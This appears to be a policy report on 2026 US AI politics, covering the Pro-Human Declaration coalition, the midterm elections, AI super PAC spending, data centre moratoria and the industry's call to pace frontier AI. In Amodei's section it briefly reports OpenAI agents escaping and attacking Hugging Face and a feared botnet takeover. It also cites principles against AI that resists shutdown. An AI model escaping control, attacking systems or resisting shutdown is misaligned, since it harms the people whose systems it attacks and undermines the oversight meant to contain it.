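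Among these Republicans, Maloy has come closest to supporting a binding limit on AI development, by backing a draft that would let the government slow it. This gives Casar some reason to hope for Republican votes for a ban on recursive self-improvement, but a power to slow development is easier to support than a ban because the government might never use it.

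## The left-right coalition against superintelligence

In March 2026, trade unions, evangelical leaders, progressive groups and right-wing populists endorsed a set of AI principles that includes a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute brought them together, having already gathered supporters from the left and right for its 2025 Statement. By April, institute co-founder Max Tegmark was joking about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). The coalition's members distrust the same companies, but they disagree about China and about who should regulate AI. Neither Congress nor the White House has yet given them a binding limit.

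### The New Orleans meeting

The best account of how the coalition formed is *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, by Nguyen, a journalist at The Verge. It describes a meeting of about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel. Tegmark had invited them, and they didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They agreed not to reveal who attended, so the account relies on people who chose to talk, several of them from the institute.

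Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives the dates as 26–28 January, and the organisers are more likely to be right. Nguyen also presents the Declaration as the result of that meeting, but Hardin (2026) writes in the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, that participants wrote it during several workshops and that the New Orleans group met to ratify it. An agenda page from the institute credits the draft preamble to the institute itself. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but did not attend the New Orleans meeting.

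At least 94 per cent of attendees approved every principle, but the institute had chosen the guests and held workshops beforehand, which makes the agreement less remarkable. It had also deliberately left out the AI industry, although Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed its previous set of principles, in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, who runs a programme at the institute, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such meetings.

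### What the signatories endorsed

The Declaration, published on 4 March, has 33 principles. One would prohibit superintelligence, with almost the same conditions for lifting the ban as the 2025 Statement. Another may be stricter, because it rules out AI designed to "autonomously self-improve", replicate itself or resist shutdown, and has no condition for lifting the ban. If "autonomously" covers AI agents that do most of the work of training their successors, this principle could stop frontier research well before anyone built superintelligence. None of the 33 principles would cap compute or pause all frontier development.

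The principles on company liability are more detailed. Developers and the businesses that deploy their AI would be liable for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls. People whose harm develops slowly would have longer to sue. Executives could face criminal penalties over banned products aimed at children or systems that cause a catastrophe. Because these rules would mostly apply after something had gone wrong, they could help a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot, but would do little to reassure someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

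The Future of Life Institute lists the signatories on the Declaration's website. The main groups, as of May 2026, were these:

| Group | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA (actors), AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Randi Weingarten |
| Religious | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim |
| Progressive | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen | Alan Minsky, Ralph Nader |
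| Conservative | Institute for Family Studies | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| AI safety | ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |

This support is easy to overstate. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, did not sign. The Verge reported that it had, based on information from the institute, then corrected the story because the AFL-CIO Tech Institute is a separate body. Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, but the association isn't on the list of organisations. The Vatican isn't either, though individual Catholics signed, including Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics at a pontifical university. The length of the list is also a poor guide to the breadth of support, since several organisations appear twice and many others are tiny businesses.

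Signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute noted that some liability provisions would need elaboration. A teachers' union could sign mainly to protect children from chatbots and give little thought to superintelligence. Its signature is therefore weaker evidence of support for a prohibition than a signature on the 2025 Statement, which asked only for a prohibition.

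### Why each group joined

Bannon, a White House strategist in President Trump's first term who now hosts a podcast, and Sanders both attack "oligarchs". Sanders said in a statement from his Senate office that he does not want the future of humanity left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Bannon said that "the Oligarchs" had lied from the beginning about the dangers of speeding up AI without guardrails (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). He has also called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", Responsible Statecraft reported.

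Sanders is more concerned with jobs. In May he said that the function of AI and robotics was "to replace human labor", according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). By September he was warning that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs.

A columnist at The Blaze, the outlet Glenn Beck founded, found it almost "jarring" to agree with Sanders about AI after years of fighting his health care and climate plans. The columnist had campaigned against what conservatives call Big Tech censorship, and feared that the same companies would use AI to shape information and culture. He shared Sanders's fears but still believed in free markets. Beck may not share the columnist's view, but the column shows how a conservative can reach this position without becoming more supportive of regulation in general.

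Weingarten's reasons were partly tactical. She told Nguyen that her union could have pressed for child safety alone, but that legislators would feel more pressure from several unions, religious groups and some conservatives acting together, which she called a "key demanding coalition". Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, cited the psychological effects of life online and the unequal distribution of wealth alongside the threat to humanity's existence.

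Religious conservatives often object to replacing people at all. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". (Transhumanists want to use technology to alter or surpass human nature.) Proof that superintelligence could be controlled would not resolve his objection or that of a union, whose members could still lose their jobs to a perfectly obedient system. Bengio might well be satisfied by such proof. So if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the coalition would probably split over whether to lift the ban.

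### The Washington assembly and China

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that several hundred people attended. The assembly came a week after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation with a warning about extinction, and days after AI executives had called for a slowdown. The published line-up included Coxon, Weingarten, Kim, Catholic Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

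Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He then called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon, who spoke after him, wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

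Sanders and Bannon are closer on chips than their speeches suggest, because the Sanders-Casar bill also provides for export controls. They disagree mainly about whether China can be a partner. In May, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* called for American and Chinese scientists to share technical information and agree on dangerous behaviours to rule out. That cooperation seems unlikely to survive Bannon's quarantine. If China were cut off from American technology, it might want a pause more because it would be falling behind, but it would have less reason to let Americans check its data centres. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent rejected Sanders's approach outright, arguing that the real danger was letting any other country set the global standard.

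They also disagree about who should act. Sanders is pursuing legislation, while Bannon thinks Congress would take too long and wants the president to slow AI by executive action. But Trump has also been an obstacle to regulation. In May he abruptly cancelled a ceremony at which he was expected to sign an order on AI regulation, after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the White House adviser David Sacks reportedly warned him about it, according to Democracy Now!. Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) reports that Bannon blames technology companies for Trump's unwillingness to regulate.

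Congress was no more receptive. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said "We cannot put a moratorium on this," arguing that China would overtake the United States (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, however, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

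The coalition is weak on the right because its best-known members there are broadcasters and activists, who have an audience but can't vote in Congress. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was on the list of speakers, and she and Josh Hawley have introduced legislation to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking. That legislation would regulate how people use AI but wouldn't stop companies from building it.

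Republican-governed Florida went further in September, when it sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis had told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, though on harm from AI companions. These efforts show that a Republican state can accept both the institute's help and the idea of restricting development, but they don't show that the coalition led Florida to seek the restriction.

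### Data centres

Opposition to data centres is the coalition's best practical test so far, because people on the left and right have tried to stop something specific. In October 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on building them. Its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea. By March 2026, dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering pauses, and both Democrats and Republicans were leading the efforts.

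Chow and Booth report that nearly 200 activists from both parties gathered in Virginia to oppose data centres. The activists were worried about the environment and blamed corporate greed.

The national campaign has done much worse. Congress has not passed the moratorium that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, and some Democrats oppose it. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, according to Fox News. Ro Khanna, usually an ally of Sanders, stopped short of supporting a moratorium. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* predicted that a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble, and it has been right about this bill.

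House leaders instead planned a September vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to shield households from higher energy costs when companies build data centres. People living near data centres who worry about their electricity bills might be satisfied with the act, even though it would not slow AI.

Opposition to data centres is poor evidence of support for a cap on training compute. Sanders's office does connect the two issues, saying that the moratorium bill is designed to "slow down the development of AI". But a company could obey a cap and still build enormous data centres to run its models for customers, leaving the neighbours no better off. Someone who wants a cap to prevent superintelligence may also have no objection to a data centre next door. A campaign against data centres can temporarily unite the two groups, but a compromise on electricity prices would probably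 divide them.

### Whether the coalition was built from above

Critics say that wealthy AI safety organisations manufactured the movement. Their main example is Humans First, a group that signed the Declaration. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the group's campaign to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and whose donors fund much work on AI risk. In March, Humans First gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall to show that AI was not a partisan issue. A month later it rebranded as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran.

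It is fair to be suspicious of Humans First, a grassroots conservative group that changed its politics in a month. Spitfire News found that the audience at one of its events leaned liberal and that the three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds in left-wing organising. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser of the March meeting, appears on the Declaration's list under the Center for AI Safety. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play". The group's origins are not evidence for that accusation.

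The charge also fits the Declaration fairly well. The Future of Life Institute invited the guests, drafted the preamble, hosted the assembly and budgeted up to $8 million for an advertising campaign. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former reporter for Bannon's podcast, had warned the New Orleans group not to expect too much from this. He said that nobody can "engineer" a pro-human movement and that the most anyone can do is inspire one.

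There is some evidence against the charge. The American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA long predate the institute and have large memberships of their own, and Weingarten said that her union had been working on AI guardrails in parallel "without knowing it". Javorsky also pointed to Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But a poll can't show that people have joined anything, and a union president's signature is weak evidence of what teachers think about superintelligence.

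The activists in Virginia are better evidence of a grassroots movement, as are the neighbours who came to a Humans First meeting in New York to ask about electricity prices. They turned up on their own initiative, though many came because of data centres. There is much less sign of local groups forming on their own to demand a ban on superintelligence.

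## The 2026 US midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which AI investors spent heavily and many candidates attacked data centres. The results suggest that candidates could support AI regulation or oppose data centres without losing many votes. It is still unknown whether calling for a pause on frontier AI would win or lose votes, because there is no clear case of a candidate winning a competitive race after campaigning for a pause.

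### Money from two wings of the industry

Most of the industry's money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. A tracker run by the writer Molly White puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Meta set up its own committees in 2025 mainly to influence state races, so a total for congressional seats would miss most of their spending.

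Two networks dominated the congressional races. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name), has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for each party.

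Neither network campaigned for a pause. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation, as long as Congress takes the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). So the two networks were fighting over how strictly to regulate AI and who should do it.

By the autumn, the side favoring lighter regulation was struggling. In late October, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

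### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a disclosure law for large AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Brown and colleagues reported that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million.

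Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores's loss alone doesn't show that the industry can defeat a legislator for regulating AI. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and the winner also took AI safety seriously. Bores had worked for Palantir, a technology company unpopular with many Democrats for its work on immigration enforcement, although he said he had quit over that work. The primary was very competitive, so the attack ads might have decided it, but he might also have lost without them. A Bores victory wouldn't have shown much support for a pause either, since the RAISE Act leaves developers free to train models of any size.

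The race may still have deterred other politicians, as Bores warned during the campaign. A state legislator considering proposing a pause now knows that the industry spent $8 million against the co-author of a disclosure law. Even a legislator who doesn't believe the ads worked could be deterred by doubt that anyone would spend $15 million to counter them.

### The November races

In the general election, a candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than their backers in the AI industry. The figures in the table come from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The two sources give different totals for South Carolina.

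| Race | AI-related money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's network | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from a group Larsen funds | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) won |
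| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the conservative Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) won |

South Carolina's result best supports the view that siding with the AI industry loses votes. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a conservative state, even though Leading the Future spent more there than on any other competitive general election race. Colorado looks like a success for the pro-safeguards side. But Marques lost in Alabama despite Public First's money and a district redrawn to favour Republicans, and Stan reports a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican whom Public First had supported in his primary, was among the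 exceptions and kept his Senate seat.

Democrats did very well almost everywhere. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, by some measures their best result since Watergate. PBS News reported in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) that most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated by President Trump. In a year when Democrats could win Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina, Andrews might well have won without mentioning data centres.

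Perhaps the most direct attack on Senator Sanders's AI agenda came in Kansas, where the Alliance for a Better Future bought an ad that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican the group supported lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, far too little to show whether the attack could work.

Success rates across many races are not much better as evidence, because committees can choose to back likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), calls it striking that Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs supporters of AI and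 data centre regulation, won all six races it spent in. That record would be impressive if the races were close, but much less so if they were safe seats or ones that the Democratic wave would have carried anyway.

### How many voters had AI in mind

In the exit poll Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though larger shares said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

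Few voters named AI when pollsters asked for a single issue. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC News poll just before the election, 3 per cent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News (2026), *AP Voter Poll*).

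These results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors and still vote mainly on the price of groceries. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the 3 per cent figure understates the issue's importance, because voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity bills and many of them would have named the cost of living instead. This is a good argument that data centres mattered, but it makes the election less relevant to a pause, since cheaper electricity might satisfy these voters.

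The 56 per cent figure also combines AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about superintelligence, or even about AI taking their jobs. Cygnal's 1 per cent is for AI alone, but it includes only people who put AI first.

It is also unclear whether the issue moved votes between the parties. The campaign group Climate Power says its exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). In the CBS exit poll, most people who opposed data centres backed Democrats. But most Republicans didn't want one in their area either, and they still mostly voted Republican.

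Some evidence suggests that the issue was a poor one to campaign on. Democratic and Republican operatives told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were performing badly, and Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests that this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue did less to set Democrats apart. Alternatively, Democrats in harder races may have been more willing to try the message, in which case they could have done worse than average even if the ads helped them.

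### What the winners promised

The winners' promises were mostly about data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on new ones, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). This was the most prominent win for a candidate seeking any AI-related halt. But Abbott had also become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and Democrats won the Texas Senate race that night, so it is hard to know how much her call for a moratorium helped. The Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia had also taken hard-line positions on data centres (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)).

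*Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collected victory speeches. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, told supporters "I do not work for data centers", and Andrews wanted local people, not billionaires and data centre companies, to make decisions. Other winners complained about Elon Musk's influence or AI deepfakes. A candidate could make any of these complaints and still want American companies to build superintelligence first.

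The midterms did little to test how voters would treat the two main sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, since Sanders was not up for election and Casar's Austin seat is safely Democratic. After the results came in, one congresswoman called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Her call may mean that some politicians now think the position is politically safe, but because she made it after the election, it doesn't show whether the position wins votes.

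### Data centres on the ballot

Local ballot measures are clearer evidence than candidate races because people voted directly on data centres. Opponents of data centres won on 40 of 41 measures. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

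These votes are also limited as evidence of support for a national pause on frontier AI. The measures were in places where data centres were already controversial, and voters there could send the buildings to another county while giving up little themselves. They could not shift the effects of a national pause elsewhere in the same way. A pause might delay new medicines for the people who voted for it, and opponents would spend far more to publicise that risk.

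Still, the data centre votes could slow AI more than anything Congress has done. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Hashim, warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in US data centre capacity. Developers need that capacity to train larger models as well as to run existing ones. How much the moratoria slow them will depend on whether they can build elsewhere, and the journalist Casey Newton, as summarised by Newsroom America, points out that they can move to other states or countries.

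### Rival readings of the result

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the campaign group Evitable, thinks the voters were really objecting to AI. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that they want a pause on AI itself and that the way to stop it is to target the chips. Some of what other observers heard fits this view. Persily thinks wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres, and participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

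People who feel like that may well be open to a pause, but Krueger's conclusion goes further than the election results support. Mamo heard the same complaints and came away opposed to a national ban on building data centres, because some parts of the country want the investment. Buchanan's own poll has evidence for both sides, since AI companies and data centres were among the industries respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on, but hardly any respondents had voted on AI.

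Public First, whose network wants safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That seems a fair description of Leading the Future's campaign, though losses among Republicans the Public First network backed suggest that the network benefited from the wave more than it caused it. Casar went further, calling the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

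Hashim's reading of the election is the most convincing. He argues that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, so this was not "the AI election", but that the people elected will now decide what happens to AI. He expects a bill regulating frontier models to pass in the first months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. Members of Congress could vote for such a bill knowing that most candidates who backed regulation won despite the industry's spending against them, but they have no comparable reassurance about supporting a pause.

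## The AI companies' call to slow down and the White House's refusal

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. President Trump rejected the idea within days. By December, six companies had made voluntary safety promises to the White House, but these don't limit how fast the companies can improve their models. Amodei opposes a pause, so campaigners for a pause or a ban would have been dissatisfied even if Trump had agreed to a slowdown.

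### A proposal, an order and a block in June

In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause frontier development that all sides could verify. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, well-resourced frontier labs in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together, on the same terms, and with some way to check that they had. Anthropic argued that one lab stopping alone would accomplish much less because it would fall behind competitors who carried on. The proposal therefore didn't oblige Anthropic to stop until its main rivals did too.

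Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But the US government had already decided to speed up AI development, and in July 2025 it published America's AI Action Plan. In the plan's introduction, reproduced by the blogger Ernest Chiang, three senior officials, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, wrote that "the AI race is America's to win". The plan's diplomatic aims include exporting American AI to allies, enforcing export controls on computing hardware more strictly, and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. A joint halt with China would be hard to reconcile with these aims.

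On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises it as an attempt to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, with agencies working "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect computer systems. Companies decide whether the government reviews their new models, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft in May because, he said, he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026).

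Later that month, the government showed that it could stop a release when it wanted to. For about two weeks, the White House blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that officials had to use export control law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety.

So the administration was willing to delay leading American models for security, despite the race with China, but it objects to slowing the whole industry. The block is a weak precedent for a slowdown because it addressed a specific fear about two products and relied on export law, which governs who may receive a technology. The government would probably struggle to use that law against a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house.

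### What the employees' letter asked for

In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI down, because society "may need the option to buy time". Zvi, who reproduced and endorsed the text, stressed that it was "not a call to change the pace of development now". Some journalists missed this distinction. CNN, for example, reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development so safety measures could catch up.

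*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories, shows 1,134 on 28 July, of whom 867 were named and 267 anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. An anonymous signature is weaker evidence of commitment than a public one, although employees who fear annoying their employer might have good reasons to withhold their names.

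Most employees did not sign. Zvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask on the day of publication that set signatures against LinkedIn's staff numbers:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers presumably include salespeople and others who don't build models, and the letter was only hours old, so the shares understate support among researchers. A much larger share of senior people signed, including Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was the only notable absence.

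The signatories also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but said he did not favour stopping. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and has since joined OpenAI, signed too. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one.

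Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising its potential. Zvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and let more people sign. He is probably right, but because the letter is vague, readers can't tell how many signatories share Soares's fears.

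Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### Amodei's September essay

By September, Amodei no longer thought preparing to slow down was enough. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced his post about a week later, when it had 172 million views. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned.

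In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within 6–12 months. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

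He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
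3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, "to the extent this is possible" and with attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch the work. That makes any later promise to slow down easier to believe, but doesn't slow anything by itself. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Instead, companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

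The second step involves an antitrust waiver. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since customers usually lose out. A deal between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models could look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as asking Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

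Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for research on the models themselves, but less convincing for other preparation. Governments could have spent the years since 2023 working out how to verify an agreement, which Amodei now presents as a serious challenge.

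### What the other executives agreed to

Amodei's rivals responded quickly, but mostly in general terms. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI posted that they agreed with his concerns, which does not necessarily mean they accept his plan.

| Executive | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed with the concerns and said OpenAI would match Anthropic | MPR News, Stanciuc |
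| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed with the concerns | MPR News |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supported Amodei's call | Garekar |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Indicated agreement" | Garekar |

None of these responses included a promise to slow down unilaterally. Altman's was the most specific, but he apparently offered to match only the access for evaluators, since that was all Anthropic had promised.

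Altman also told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and that the company had discussed pausing tests. The delay might spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't limit training. By the end of the month, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

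### Trump's answer

Trump gave his main answer on 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that unspecified "negative forces" were raising the subject and warning of things that wouldn't happen.

The next day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the danger "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) adds that he described the push for a slowdown as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. The claim of a Chinese scheme is odd in Amodei's case, since he wants to keep export controls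 on China. On social media Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

Trump made two arguments. The first was that AI can't get out of control. If so, there is no reason to slow down, whatever China does. The evidence for that claim is poor, since OpenAI's agents had already got out of its control in July, though nobody was hurt. His argument about China is more serious because it might hold even if the risk is real, but it assumes the winner can control what it builds. Carroll, one of the July signatories, feared a race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together".

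Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would give companies time without the United States losing its lead. But if the democracies slowed down first and China never joined, that would be true only until China caught up.

Huang was more polite than Trump. He acknowledged the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower, presumably Coxon, but said that the panic had created a false choice between rapid progress and safety. He is partly right, because companies can do more safety research without slowing anything else, and customers will pay more for AI they trust. But if a model is ready to train before anyone knows how to make it safe, its developer has to choose between waiting and training it anyway. Huang also has a commercial interest in companies not slowing down, because Nvidia sells them chips.

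### Whether the companies wanted protection from competitors

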